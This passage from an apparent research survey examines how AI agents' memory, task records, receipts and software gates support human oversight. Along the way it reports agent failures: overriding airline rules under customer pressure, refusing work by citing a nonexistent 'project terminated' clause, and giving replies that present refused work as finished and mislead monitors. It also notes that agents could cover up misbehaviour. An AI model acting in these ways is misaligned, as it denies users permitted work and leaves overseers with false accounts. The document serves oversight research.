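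In the three comparable systems, preferences about how to be helped survived much better than past events. Recovery of preferences was .76 to .77 from the whole store and barely fell with search, while recovery of past events was .42 to .45 from the whole store and .24 to .35 with search. Users state preferences openly and often, but may mention an event once, in passing. The hidden trait was also often the connection between an event and what it led to, and a system can record the event without the connection. An overseer would probably care about such one-off facts, because exceptions and accidents tend to come up only once.

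The score measures completeness for 31 chosen traits. A store could also hold false statements about other matters and lose no points.

### Where an entry came from

To check whether an entry is true, an overseer needs its provenance. Zhu and Wu define provenance as the entry's origin (such as a conversation, a document or a model's inference), a creation time that nobody can change, and a pointer to the original material. For the note about stairs, this might be "conversation, 12 March, message 7".

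The system has to save these details when it writes the entry, because it may later merge several remarks into one sentence or delete the messages. An investigator could search old conversations for passages that resemble the entry, but a resemblance doesn't show that the entry came from them.

Research on auditing agents' memory has lagged behind research on making memory work. In June 2026, Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the stages of memory they address, allowing each to count under more than one. They found 269 on retrieval, 200 on writing and only 88 on auditing, and called the auditing work "shallow where it exists". They explain that if a system doesn't record where its entries came from or which entries led to which action, an auditor can inspect only the current contents. They think a proper entry needs seven fields besides its content, including who authorised it, whom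 it applies to and where it came from, and report that most systems represent only the content explicitly. The 435 works aren't a census of the field, but most of the searches targeted work on oversight and control of memory, so the shortage is unlikely to come from the searchers overlooking such work.

One of the more concrete tools, from 2023, displays an agent's memories as objects on a screen. A person can change a memory and watch whether the agent behaves differently, which is a laborious but direct way to test whether that memory affects what the agent does.

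Recording where an entry came from doesn't show whether it is justified. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (September 2026), Liu and Zhao checked 400 unedited memories from two collections of long conversations. The model that wrote each memory had cited earlier passages. Liu and Zhao judged whether those passages supported the memory, then judged again with up to 12 more passages that predated it.

The citations alone were insufficient for 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51% in the other. The extra passages supplied the missing support for about 60% of these, leaving roughly a fifth of all the memories unsupported. An auditor would therefore have rejected many sound memories by relying on the citations, and accepted many unsound ones by taking the memories on trust. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the search for extra passages could miss evidence and models did most of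 the judging, although human reviewers agreed with them on 96% of a sample.

One of the failures shows how reasonable an unsupported memory can look. A user called Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive circle of friends and contacts. The memory recorded that she was actively building the academy with her circle's support. Her hope and her circle had both come up in the conversation, but she had not said that work on the academy was under way or that anyone was helping with it.

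Liu and Zhao therefore count a memory as supported only if the evidence covers everything it asserts, including the connections. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved, that they had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. Zhu and Wu's system lets an answer cite only entries that the model has opened, which they say excludes fabrication. This rule does exclude invented sources, but it doesn't exclude unsupported claims that draw on real passages, as the entry about the academy did.

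Liu and Zhao tried having another model check each memory before it enters the store. The three openly available models they tested let through between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and the method. Giving the checker more of the conversation helped it keep sound memories whose citations were incomplete, but it also made two of the three models accept more unsupported ones. Related passages seem to have caused this. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant passages, acceptance of false combinations fell from 65–88% to 0–10%.

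Stricter checking also led some models to reject sound memories. Liu and Zhao asked the models to verify four more details, all of them true, about memories that were already sound. Acceptance fell from 97% to 36% with Llama and from 93% to 3% with Gemma, but hardly changed with Qwen. Larger models may well be better at this, but Liu and Zhao didn't test them.

Stored memories can also become less accurate over time, because many systems periodically rewrite them. Liu and Zhao followed entries through repeated rewriting. With Gemma, the share of entries in which the timing of an event had changed rose from 8% at extraction to 70% by the fourth round. The share in which an event's status had changed, such as a plan that had become a fact, rose from 16% to 78%. With Qwen, both shares exceeded 90%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase,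 but a pointer to the original words becomes more valuable as an entry ages.

When an agent can write its own record, overseers also need to check what it writes. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (METR, 2026), Rein advises overseers who treat an agent as a potential adversary to regard its transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input.

### Memory that users can see and memory they can't

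An outside auditor can't open a commercial assistant's memory store. Some assistants offer a page that lists what they have remembered, which a user might reasonably assume is complete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, November 2026), an audit of five assistants, compared these pages with what the assistants could recall.

The researchers invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, from diet to medical history, and chose unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they used free accounts to mention these attributes in the course of ordinary tasks, without ever asking the assistant to remember them. They then deleted the chat history but left the assistant's separate long-term memory in place, and looked for the attributes in three ways:

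| Assistant | Listed on the memory page | Given in answer to "What do you remember about me?" | Given in answer to a question about each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |

Direct questions revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory pages did. Claude's figures were equal, but the three methods did not all reveal the same attributes, since together they revealed 31%, more than any one of them alone.

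Jarin and colleagues conclude that the assistants hold memories that users can't see, which is the natural reading of the results, though a test from outside can't establish where the information was stored. When the researchers also deleted the long-term memory and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still gave the right value in 27% of its answers to direct questions. Some of what they attributed to hidden memory may therefore have come from deleted chats that the company's systems hadn't fully removed. The distinction makes little difference to the user, since the page is an incomplete record in either case.

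Asking the assistant isn't a dependable substitute for the page. In one test, Copilot denied having the user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it when prompted less directly. Indirect requests also brought out health details that direct questions had missed. An auditor without access to the store would have to ask about the same fact in several ways, and even then could not treat a denial as proof that the assistant had no record of it.

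The audit also examined how easily pasted text can get into memory. The researchers pasted in material such as an email or personal notes containing words like "remember", then asked for a routine job such as a summary. The share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%, and Claude's rose from 31% to 47%. In ordinary use Claude had stored no identifying details such as phone numbers and email addresses, but with the pasted text it stored half of them. A memory entry containing only a phone number would look the same whether the user had asked the assistant to keep it or had merely pasted an old email, so a reader would need to know the entry's origin to tell the difference.

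## Task records that are shown, turned into instructions, or enforced

An agent may remember that a traveller can't manage stairs but forget that it has already booked their hotel, and so may pay for the same room twice. It needs a record of the task itself that shows which steps it has finished, which ones the user has cancelled, and which have to wait for something else.

Developers usually test an agent as a whole, which makes it hard to tell how much of its reliability comes from a task record. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) keeps the model and tasks the same and varies only how strongly the record influences the agent. It compares showing the agent the record, turning the record into instructions, and using it to block wrong actions.

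### The task-state machine

Zhang and colleagues call their record a *task-state machine*, and write it as

G = (V, E, σ, α)

V is the set of steps in the project. E lists the prerequisites as pairs (u, v), where step v requires step u. The function σ gives each step one of four statuses, and α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered again in the current request.

| Status | When a step has it | What the agent should do if the user asks for the step |
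|---|---|---|
| CANCELLED | The user has cancelled it | Decline |
| DONE | A receipt for it exists | Confirm that it is done, or repeat it if the user has ordered a repeat |
| BLOCKED | At least one prerequisite isn't done | Say what is missing |
| TODO | None of the above | Do it exactly once |

Suppose a trip has three steps: choose a hotel, book it, and reserve parking there. Each step requires the one before it, so at the start the first is TODO and the other two are BLOCKED. A receipt for the first step changes the booking from BLOCKED to TODO. If the user then decides to travel by train, parking becomes CANCELLED and stays CANCELLED even after the booking goes through. A user can also change the prerequisites halfway through a project.

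An agent can break these rules in six ways. It can repeat a finished step, carry out a cancelled step, carry out a blocked step, skip a required step, do a step that nobody asked for, or refuse to repeat a step when the user has authorised it.

### Why only a receipt marks a step as done

Software works out every status from the cancellations, prerequisites and receipts, so the agent can't make a step DONE by saying it is. If the agent's word were enough, one false claim would unlock the steps that depend on the missing work and later give the agent a reason not to do that work.

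In the main experiment, the agent carried out a step by writing a line with two codes, such as RC-4808/#W1941. The first is the step's completion code, which identifies the step and appears only in the project plan. The second is a work-order number from the user's latest message, which shows that the agent was acting on this request and hadn't copied an old line. This is weaker than a real receipt, because the agent writes the line itself and does no other work. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built a version with working tools, in which each tool stamps the work-order number into a file.

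Other researchers have tried to make receipts harder to fake. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software around the model signs a receipt for every tool call that records the tool's name, the input and output, the number of results and the time. If the model reports five results and the receipt records three, a checker finds the mismatch. It can also find calls that the model invented or left out of its account. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) applies the idea to whole tasks. A task counts as complete only if every required claim has a valid receipt and recalculating from the receipts gives the same values. For auditors, *Actions with Receipts* (2026) links each claim to the passage that supports it, the version of that source, and the sequence of actions that came before the claim.

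A receipt shows that an action happened, but not that it was the right one. If an agent books a hotel in the centre for someone who wants to stay in the north, the receipt is still valid. *When May an Agent Stop?* therefore guarantees a correct result only if someone has stated the requirements correctly.

### Four versions of the same project

Zhang and colleagues generated projects in which a user gives the agent a plan for buying equipment and then sends 44 messages. The user asks for steps out of order and revises the plan midway. Every project contains the same traps: two requests for blocked steps, two new requests for finished steps, and a question about the cancelled step. It also contains one genuine instruction to repeat something.

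The agent received the state of the task in one of four ways:

1. **Transcript.** The agent has the plan and the conversation so far, and works out the state for itself.
2. **Checklist.** Software adds a list of every step and its status to each message. The list comes from the program that generated the project, so it is always correct.
3. **Directive.** A *matcher*, which is a separate call to the same language model, decides which step the user means. Software then adds a line such as "step s10 is already DONE. Do not redo it".
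4. **Enforcement.** The agent receives the same directive, and a *gate*, an ordinary program, also compares each booking with the recorded state and rejects any that breaks the rules.

For the last two, the agent's own model extracted the steps and prerequisites from the plan, so unlike the checklist, that state could contain mistakes.

### A finished step, booked twice

In one ten-step project, the agent obtained an insurance certificate for a delivery at turn 15. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number, but didn't tell it to redo anything. The plan required the agent to do each step once, and to confirm a finished step if the user mentioned it again.

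The agent that had only the transcript booked the insurance a second time. The agent with the checklist also booked it again, writing that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed". The agent with a directive confirmed the earlier booking and did nothing more. The agent behind the gate also cited the earlier booking, so the gate had nothing to block.

The checklist was accurate and readable, and the agent had evidently read it. At that turn it had no causal use.

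To find out what the agent was relying on, Zhang and colleagues took 248 such turns from the transcript-only runs of Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. They changed one thing at a time and had the model answer each turn again eight times:

| What they changed | Replies that booked the finished step again |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Added the accurate checklist to the user's message | 10% |
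| Added an instruction not to redo the step to the user's message | 1% |
| Put the same instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions before the conversation | 9% |
| Rewrote the agent's earlier booking as ordinary prose | 36% |
| Deleted the agent's earlier booking | 79% |

The model seems to have relied largely on its own earlier booking line to judge whether a step was finished. When it repeated a step, it usually checked the prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead without mentioning that the step was already done. Its reasoning would have looked sensible to someone reading the reply, but it addressed whether the step could be done rather than whether it still needed doing.

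Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, often wrote correctly that the step was done and that it wouldn't book again, then wrote the booking line anyway. This happened in 58 of the 103 repeats that Zhang and colleagues examined. The text format seems to be mostly responsible, because the model repeated finished steps only 2% of the time when it had to call a tool.

### Success across whole projects

Zhang and colleagues counted a project as a success only if the agent completed all 44 turns without making any of the six errors. These are the results for 128 ten-step projects in each condition. "With reasoning" means the model wrote out its reasoning before every reply.

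| How the state reached the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Without reasoning, the larger model did better with each row down the table. With reasoning, it did about as well from the transcript as from the checklist, and none of the differences between neighbouring rows is statistically clear. In longer projects, with fifteen steps and more prerequisites, the checklist still raised its success rate with reasoning from 63% to 88%, and directives and enforcement added little.

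A clearer plan also helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, used reasoning and had only the transcript. It completed 16 of 32 fifteen-step projects when the plan didn't state that each step should happen once, and all 32 when it did. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do well on projects of this size without a gate, at least if someone had written the rules down.

The main scoring may understate how well the checklist works. Agents sometimes declined a request correctly but cited a booking code, and the scoring counted this as a booking. When Zhang and colleagues excused such cases, the larger model's success rate without reasoning was 50% with the transcript, 79% with the checklist, 90% with directives and 98% with enforcement. Under this scoring, most of the improvement comes from showing the state at all, and the further gains from directives and enforcement are no longer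 statistically clear for ten-step projects.

The version with real tools avoids this problem, because a tool call can't also serve as a polite citation. On 50 projects per condition, the larger model succeeded 34% of the time with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with enforcement. Directives therefore seem to have a real advantage over a checklist for this model. Enforcement adds almost nothing to directives, because the gate never had to refuse a tool call.

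### A ledger that the agent writes itself

Zhang and colleagues told the larger model to keep its own ledger by writing lines that marked steps as DONE, CANCELLED or TODO. Nobody checked the ledger, but software showed it back to the model on every turn. Oddly, without reasoning, the model completed more of the ten-step projects with this ledger (70%) than with the checklist that was always correct (55%).

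Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status commits a model to it more strongly than reading one does. This fits the finding that the model relied on its own booking lines, but the evidence is weak. If citations inside refusals don't count as bookings, the figures for the two records are nearly equal, at 81% and 79%. The model also repeated steps that its own ledger already showed as DONE, which accounted for 24 of the 26 repeats that Zhang and colleagues traced in the ten-step projects. Chen and colleagues found that requiring a state field in a single decision barely improved the models' choices, so any benefit of writing state down may depend on carrying it through a longer task.

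Ordinary memory systems were a poor replacement for a task record. When Mem0, which stores extracted facts, replaced most of the transcript, the agent completed none of the 128 ten-step projects. A similarity search can miss what the current request depends on, as with the note about stairs. Retrieval was more useful as an addition to the full transcript. Adding the five most similar past exchanges raised success from 38% to 67%, apparently because the agent saw its own earlier booking line next to the new request.

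### Obedience, and errors in the state

How much a checklist helps depends on how much attention the agent gives it. Directives leave the agent less to work out, but the agent still has to follow them. In the fifteen-step projects without reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of the directives not to carry out a step, Qwen3-235B followed 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all 180 it received.

Even 95% isn't quite good enough for a long project. Each project contained five or six of these directives, and 17% of projects had at least one lapse. If the lapses were independent, the share would have been about a quarter, but they tended to fall in the same projects.

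Enforcement, by contrast, doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A simple program that remembered nothing and tried to book every request succeeded in 99% of projects with the gate in place. The gate's success rate therefore shows mainly that its state was correct. An auditor who looked only at completed projects could easily mistake a careless model for a careful one, and would need the log of refused bookings to tell them apart.

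A gate that blocks wrong actions can't make the agent take the right one. Across 1,280 projects with the larger model, the agent behind the gate failed 68 times to carry out a step it should have carried out. In 35 of these cases, the extracted state wrongly showed the step as blocked. In 16, the agent wrote a wrong code, and in 17 it declined despite a directive to go ahead. Nine of those refusals cited a "project terminated" clause that didn't exist.

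Zhang and colleagues tested how much the gate depended on its state by corrupting it. They randomly switched steps between done and not done, and removed some prerequisites. With the larger model and no reasoning, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of slightly under one such error per project, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with six or seven.

The type of error mattered a great deal. In all 12 projects whose only error was to mark an unfinished step as DONE, the project failed. A lost DONE mark was fatal in 7 of 14 projects, and a missing prerequisite in none of 16. When the state wrongly showed a step as done, the directive told the agent not to do it, the agent usually obeyed, and the work never happened. The gate refused nothing, so there was no warning. (The receipts themselves stayed correct, which matters for repairing the state.)

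This is unusually clear evidence of causal use, and it also shows why causal use isn't always desirable. An overseer can correct an agent by editing a record that controls it, but the agent will follow errors in that record just as closely.

### When the software misunderstands the request

The gate can have a perfect record and still apply it to the wrong step. In the main experiment the user's wording was close to that of the plan, and the matcher almost always identified the right step. Zhang and colleagues then had another model reword the requests, and repeated 64 of the fifteen-step projects with Qwen3-235B without reasoning:

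| How the state reached the agent | Original wording | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Directive | 92% | 58% |
| Enforcement | 100% | 78% |

The matcher was still right on about 98% of the turns tested. Nearly all its mistakes came from matching "the major equipment acquisition", which stood for "place the main equipment order", to a different equipment step. If that step was finished, software reported to the agent that the work was already done, and the agent acted on that report. Given only the transcript, the same model interpreted the phrase correctly.

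The changes for the transcript and checklist could be due to chance, while the drops for directives and enforcement are clear. Enforcement still did best, but directives lost their lead over the checklist. A small error rate matters here because the gate turns a guess about what the user meant into an instruction stated as certain.

Some requests could refer to either of two available steps, and the agent should have asked which one the user meant. With the gate in place, it booked one without asking in 32 of 111 cases, about as often as with the transcript alone. Both steps were permissible, so the gate blocked neither. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a gate show which step it has identified and ask the user when it can't identify one. Showing the step would also give an overseer a chance to notice the kind of mistake that the rewording caused.

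### Refused work that looks finished

These success rates all measure whether the agent did the right work. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether people would detect more errors if they could see the task record. One of their results shows how better performance can leave a reader worse informed.

When the gate refused a booking, the agent normally received notice on the next turn, after the user had already seen its reply. In the fifteen-step projects with Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused bookings came in replies with no sign of a refusal, so a person reading the conversation would have assumed that the work was complete. With the larger model, this happened in 9 of 27 cases.

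When the gate reported the refusal immediately and the agent rewrote its reply, none of the smaller model's 89 refused turns read as completed work, and its success rate didn't fall.

Until that change, the transcript and the receipts disagreed about the task. The gate had prevented the wrong action, so the agent's score was fine, but a monitor that read only the conversation would have been misled about the state of the world, as would a user who saw a confirmation and stopped checking. An overseer of such a system should see the receipts and refusals as well as the agent's replies.

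### Airline rules

Zhang and colleagues also used a benchmark they hadn't designed, the airline part of τ²-bench. In it, simulated customers ask an agent to change or cancel bookings, and software compares the final database with the correct one. The agent has a document of airline rules, but its tools don't enforce them all. For example, a tool will cancel a ticket even if the rules forbid it.

These errors are hard for an operator to see. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of failures by GPT-4o mini, an older, inexpensive model, left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. A monitor watching for error messages would have missed those failures.

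The agent's model turned the airline's rules into 16 checks that ordinary software could run. Zhang and colleagues then compared four conditions for Qwen3-235B, with 100 runs in each:

| What happened when the agent used a tool | Tasks passed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 39% | 26 |
| Software showed the relevant facts and rules | 52% | 4 |
| Software stopped a forbidden change once, but allowed it if the agent tried again | 49% | 8 |
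| Software refused forbidden changes | 54% | 0 |

The three interventions are too close to rank by tasks passed. Refusal was the only one that prevented every change the checks covered. When the agent could override a warning, it sometimes did so under pressure from the customer. In one case it wrote, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture".

The gate made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73.0% of tasks without it and 75.5% with it. This model was already much better at the tasks and rarely attempted anything the checks could catch. Its remaining errors were mostly things like choosing the wrong flight for a change that the rules allowed. As with the request for a central hotel, these errors don't violate a rule.

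Reddy and colleagues independently found a similar benefit from gates on the airline tasks. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat produced almost the same gain. One of the four gates produced nearly all of the improvement. All of that gate's interventions were correct, but only 5% of another's were, so somebody has to audit the gates too. Gates added little in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already checked their own rules.

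In *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), software copies the results of successful database lookups into a ledger, shows the ledger to the model and uses it to block forbidden changes. After the agent changes a record, it has to look the record up again before the ledger reflects the change, so the ledger holds what the database returned rather than what the agent expected to happen.

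With the model Kimi K2.5, this raised success on retail tasks from 57.5% to 70.6%. On telecom tasks, where customers can also change settings, success fell from 90.8% to 76.5%, and two other models also did worse on single attempts. Across all domains, about 70% of the remaining failures were actions the agent should have taken but didn't, which a gate can't fix. Developers also have to write and maintain the rules and the ledger's layout for each new domain.

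### When the difficulty is noticing the moment

A task record is less useful when the agent knows what it has to do but not when. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this with a simulated week of 80 short scenes. The agent has tasks such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens, and in each scene it must choose which are due, while plans change and false options appear. Some cues are on a clock or in a message inbox, which the agent can't see unless it checks. The best of the eight set-ups tested had an average F1 score of 65.1% across eight models.

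Zhang and colleagues tested their four ways of using the record on this week and averaged the results over four runs. The matcher now had to decide from the scene whether a task was due, and the gate refused any task the matcher hadn't identified as due.

| How the state reached the agent | F1, Qwen3-235B | F1, Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | .67 | .63 |
| Checklist of tasks and their cues | .77 | .72 |
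| Directive | .71 | .72 |
| Enforcement of the matcher's judgement | .70 | .55 |

For the smaller model, enforcing the task record was worse than having no separate record. Its matcher recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate blocked an average of 21.5 choices per run, of which 16.8 were correct. A different gate that blocked only tasks the record showed as finished or cancelled scored .66, so most of the harm came from enforcing the matcher's guesses.

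The larger model's own ledger scored .71 here, below the checklist's .77. The order was reversed in the equipment projects, which is another reason for caution about the self-written ledger. The checklist reminded the agent of each task's cue but didn't make it look at the hidden sources, and the larger model missed all 15 tasks whose cues appeared in hidden sources other than the clock.

Since all the runs used the same week, these figures don't show how much the results would vary with other schedules. They do suggest limiting enforcement to conditions software can check, such as whether a receipt exists. Deciding whether a vague remark means it is time to act takes judgement, and a gate that enforced that decision would make a language model's guess binding.

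### Where existing agent systems fit

Many agents keep their plans in the transcript. ReAct, an influential method from 2023, has a model alternate between reasoning and actions in one running text. This text is the only record of progress, as in the transcript condition, and nothing makes the model follow what it wrote.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can save an agent's state outside the prompt and restore it later. This makes the state easier to inspect, but LangGraph itself doesn't define what it means for a step to be finished or cancelled, though developers can add stricter rules. Zhang and colleagues class LangGraph with the checklist, but they also used it to build their own gate for real tools.

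*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a more structured system from Microsoft, in which a lead agent directs several others and keeps two ledgers. The task ledger contains known facts, facts to look up, guesses and a plan. In the progress ledger, the lead agent repeatedly answers five questions, including whether the task is complete and whether the team is going in circles. If the team makes too little progress, the lead agent rewrites the plan. Separating facts from guesses would help an overseer, since most records omit uncertainty. But a model writes both ledgers, and none of the agents has to follow the plan exactly. The lead agent also decides for itself whether the task is complete, so the ledger records its claim rather than independent evidence.

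Some systems advise an agent first and block it if the advice fails. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on written procedures, such as making a hospital appointment, with users who departed from the expected order. On the paper's own dataset, the full system succeeded 57% of the time. Removing the blocking lowered this only to 56%, while removing the advice as well lowered it to 44%. But on one of the two public datasets, most of the benefit came from blocking. A language model judged these outcomes, so the small differences deserve some caution.

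Workflow engines such as Temporal and Airflow are the established way to enforce task state. Businesses use them to run processes whose steps depend on one another. The engine keeps the record, starts a step only when its prerequisites are complete, and can resume after a crash. Developers write the process in advance, whereas the software in Zhang and colleagues' experiments extracted it from a conversation. Writing it in advance avoids extraction errors but makes it harder to accommodate a user who changes the plan partway through.

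Developers can also put language models inside such an engine. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) gives each model a limited job. For example, a model that carries out a credit check is not allowed to approve the loan, because that decision comes later in the process. When the process reaches a fork, software works out which branches the recorded values allow. A model then chooses a branch based on this result and the company's policy, and the software checks that the branch exists. The engine can therefore stop the model from inventing a route, but choosing the right one still depends partly on the model's judgement.

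## Probabilistic beliefs and symbolic world models

A receipt can show that an agent booked a hotel room, but not whether the hotel's lift works or the seller is honest. The agent has to estimate such facts from partial evidence. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises agents' memory systems for inferring something like a user's preference from incomplete evidence, then storing the inference as settled fact. A belief state in the strict sense also records how uncertain the inference is.

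### A belief calculated outside the language model

One way to get such a belief state is to have ordinary software do the arithmetic and leave only the choice of action to the language model. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, describe a system of this kind, which they tested in September 2026:

1. Designers list every hidden state the world could be in. They also supply two tables, one for how each action changes the state and one for how likely each observation is in each state.
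2. The engine gives every state a starting probability.
3. After each action and observation, it applies the same update as in the tiger problem.
4. It writes the new probabilities into a prompt, next to a fixed description of the task and the available actions.
5. The language model names one action. Its next call starts afresh, with only the fixed description and the new probabilities.

The model isn't given the earlier actions and observations, so unlike the neural dialogue systems, it can't use them instead of the belief. The engine also logs the belief before and after every update, along with the action and observation that produced the update, so an investigator could replay the whole calculation.

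In theory, the language model doesn't need the history as long as the belief is correct, and Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the classical results on belief states cover an agent built this way. The proof doesn't show that the language model will choose good actions based on the belief. It also assumes that the list of states is complete, that the tables are right and don't change over time, and that the model receives only the belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of the guarantees hold if the tables are wrong.

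### Tigers and networks

Chattopadhayay and Halder compared the engine with two simpler agents, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One saw only the latest observation. The other kept its belief in ordinary language, as a short summary that the model rewrote on every turn and that replaced the history. The comparison with this second agent matters most because it tests whether an agent needs probabilities or just some written belief.

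The agents played the tiger problem and attacked a simulated network of six machines. Each machine was either vulnerable or hardened, so the network had 64 possible hidden states. Scans missed 15% of the vulnerable machines and wrongly flagged 10% of the hardened ones.

| Average over 40 runs | Latest observation only | Belief in ordinary language | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: opened the right door | 80% | 80% | 95% |
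| Tiger: score | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| Network: machines broken into, out of 6 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.53 |
| Network: score | −5.40 | 7.87 | −2.80 |

On the tiger problem, both simpler agents opened a door after a single sound in every run, which loses 6.5 points on average. With the engine, the model listened 1.45 more times on average before it opened a door. When the researchers stopped the engine from using observations, the belief stayed at 50–50 and the model kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 runs, which is good evidence that the belief causally affected the model's actions.

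The evidence that the engine improves performance is much weaker. In a separate set of 25 runs with the same settings, the agent opened the right door only 84% of the time and averaged −9.23 points, so the 95% was probably partly luck. On the network, the agent with the ordinary-language belief had the highest average score, although the differences could easily be due to chance. Across 24 pairs of histories that justified the same belief, it changed its action somewhat more often than the engine's agent did.

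The paper's abstract reports improvements over six rival methods on both tasks, but the budget covered only the two methods in the table. Nobody compared the engine with a model that reasons at length over its full transcript, as most agents now do.

### Auditing suspicion in a game of Werewolf

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) uses the party game Werewolf, in which some players lie, to study agents whose evidence may be deceptive. Three of the nine players are werewolves, who secretly kill someone each night. During the day, everyone talks and votes on whom to expel. The good side includes a seer, who can check one player a night, and a witch, who can save or poison someone.

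Software outside the language model kept, for each player, a probability for every role that each other player might have. It updated these after claims, votes and deaths:

log-odds after = log-odds before + weight × direction × credibility

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and each event adds the product of a weight, a direction and a credibility to them. The weight depends on the kind of event, the direction on whether the event points towards or away from a role, and the credibility on how far the observer trusts the source. Suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that player 5 is a werewolf, and someone accuses player 5. With a weight of 1, suspicion rises to 49% if the credibility is 0.8, but only to 34% if it is 0.2. The designers set these factors by hand, so the results aren't exact Bayesian probabilities, but anyone can trace a change in suspicion to the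 event that caused it.

The system logged every speech, vote, night action and death, each model call with its retries and substitutions, and each belief with the event that changed it. After the game, researchers could compare all this with the true roles. Gao and colleagues propose using the log to sort failures roughly like this:

| What the log contains at the time of a bad decision | Likely problem |
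|---|---|
| Similar suspicion of several players | Weak evidence |
| One clear suspect, but the agent chose somebody else | Poor use of the belief |
| A failed model call, with a default action in its place | Infrastructure fault |

A person still has to review cases of the middle kind, because a werewolf may vote against a fellow werewolf to seem innocent. The study describes these categories but doesn't count the decisions in each.

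Infrastructure faults could distort the results because they don't hurt both sides equally. If the witch's model call fails, she loses her turn, while other werewolves can make up for one who fails. To test for this, the researchers played 100 games with 32 running at once instead of four, and no calls failed under either load. The good side won 30% of those games, compared with 39% when four ran at once. That gap could be chance, but nothing in the error log explains it.

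### The instruction to trust the belief

The main comparison used 400 of the 1,080 games. The agents saw their beliefs in 200 of them and didn't in the other 200, which had the same starting conditions. The good side won 39% of the games when the agents saw their beliefs and 20.5% when they didn't, a difference too large to be chance. The witch was also more careful when the agents saw their beliefs. She poisoned someone in 11 games instead of 29, and poisoned one of her own side 4 times instead of 22.

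Other results cast doubt on whether the beliefs helped the good players find the werewolves. The good side won 25% of games when only its own players saw beliefs, and 31% when only the werewolves did. Players chose the top suspect in their belief only about a fifth of the time. The agents without beliefs kept a prompt designed around beliefs, with the contents removed, which may have handicapped them. Gao and colleagues therefore leave the cause open and suggest repeating the experiment with shuffled beliefs to separate the effect of the information from that of the prompt.

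Telling players more firmly to follow a useful belief made little difference. The researchers compared 80 games with the firmer prompt to 80 with the usual one. Agreement with the top suspect rose from 25% to 28%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, a difference well within chance.

The belief often seems to have been too flat to be worth following. In the games where only the good side had beliefs, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random guess at the start. On average, real werewolves got a probability only 4 percentage points higher than other players. Ordering agents to act on such a belief would have given a weak guess too much authority, much as the gate did when Zhang and colleagues had it enforce a model's judgement of which tasks were due. But because the instruction barely changed what the agents did, the experiment doesn't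 show what would happen if they obeyed.

The belief log was most useful to an overseer here as a reason not to adopt a change that sounded right. It was less necessary for the finding about poison, which needs only a list of who was poisoned and the true roles. The beliefs came from hand-written rules, so the log records what the evidence supported under those rules. The language model itself may have suspected someone else.

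### Rules and the mechanisms behind them

An agent can record that a hotel's lift is probably broken, but to predict what will happen if it books a room there anyway, it needs a model of how its actions change the world. In *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (June 2026), Shindo, Deng and colleagues built such a model from readable parts instead of looking for one inside a neural network.

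Their agents play Atari-style games. *Predicates* turn the positions of objects into facts, such as "a diver is to the left". Weighted rules then turn the facts into actions. In Seaquest, a game about a submarine that rescues divers and has to surface for air, some simplified rules might be:

| If this is true | Then | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen is low | Go up | 5 |
| A diver is to the left | Go left | 3 |
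| An enemy is to the right | Go left | 1 |

The agent adds up the weights for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If all three facts hold, "up" beats "left" by 5 to 4. If somebody lowers the first weight to 3, the submarine goes left and may run out of air. The rules have causal use by construction, since nothing else chooses the action. A language model proposes changes to them during training but doesn't play the game.

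Separate entries, called *mechanism memory*, predict what actions will do. One might predict that going up while oxygen is low refills the tank. Researchers can test it by intervening:

1. Save the game at a chosen moment.
2. Take a short series of actions, such as the ones before a lost life, and change one of them.
3. Play the series in the real game from the saved point, and record what happens.
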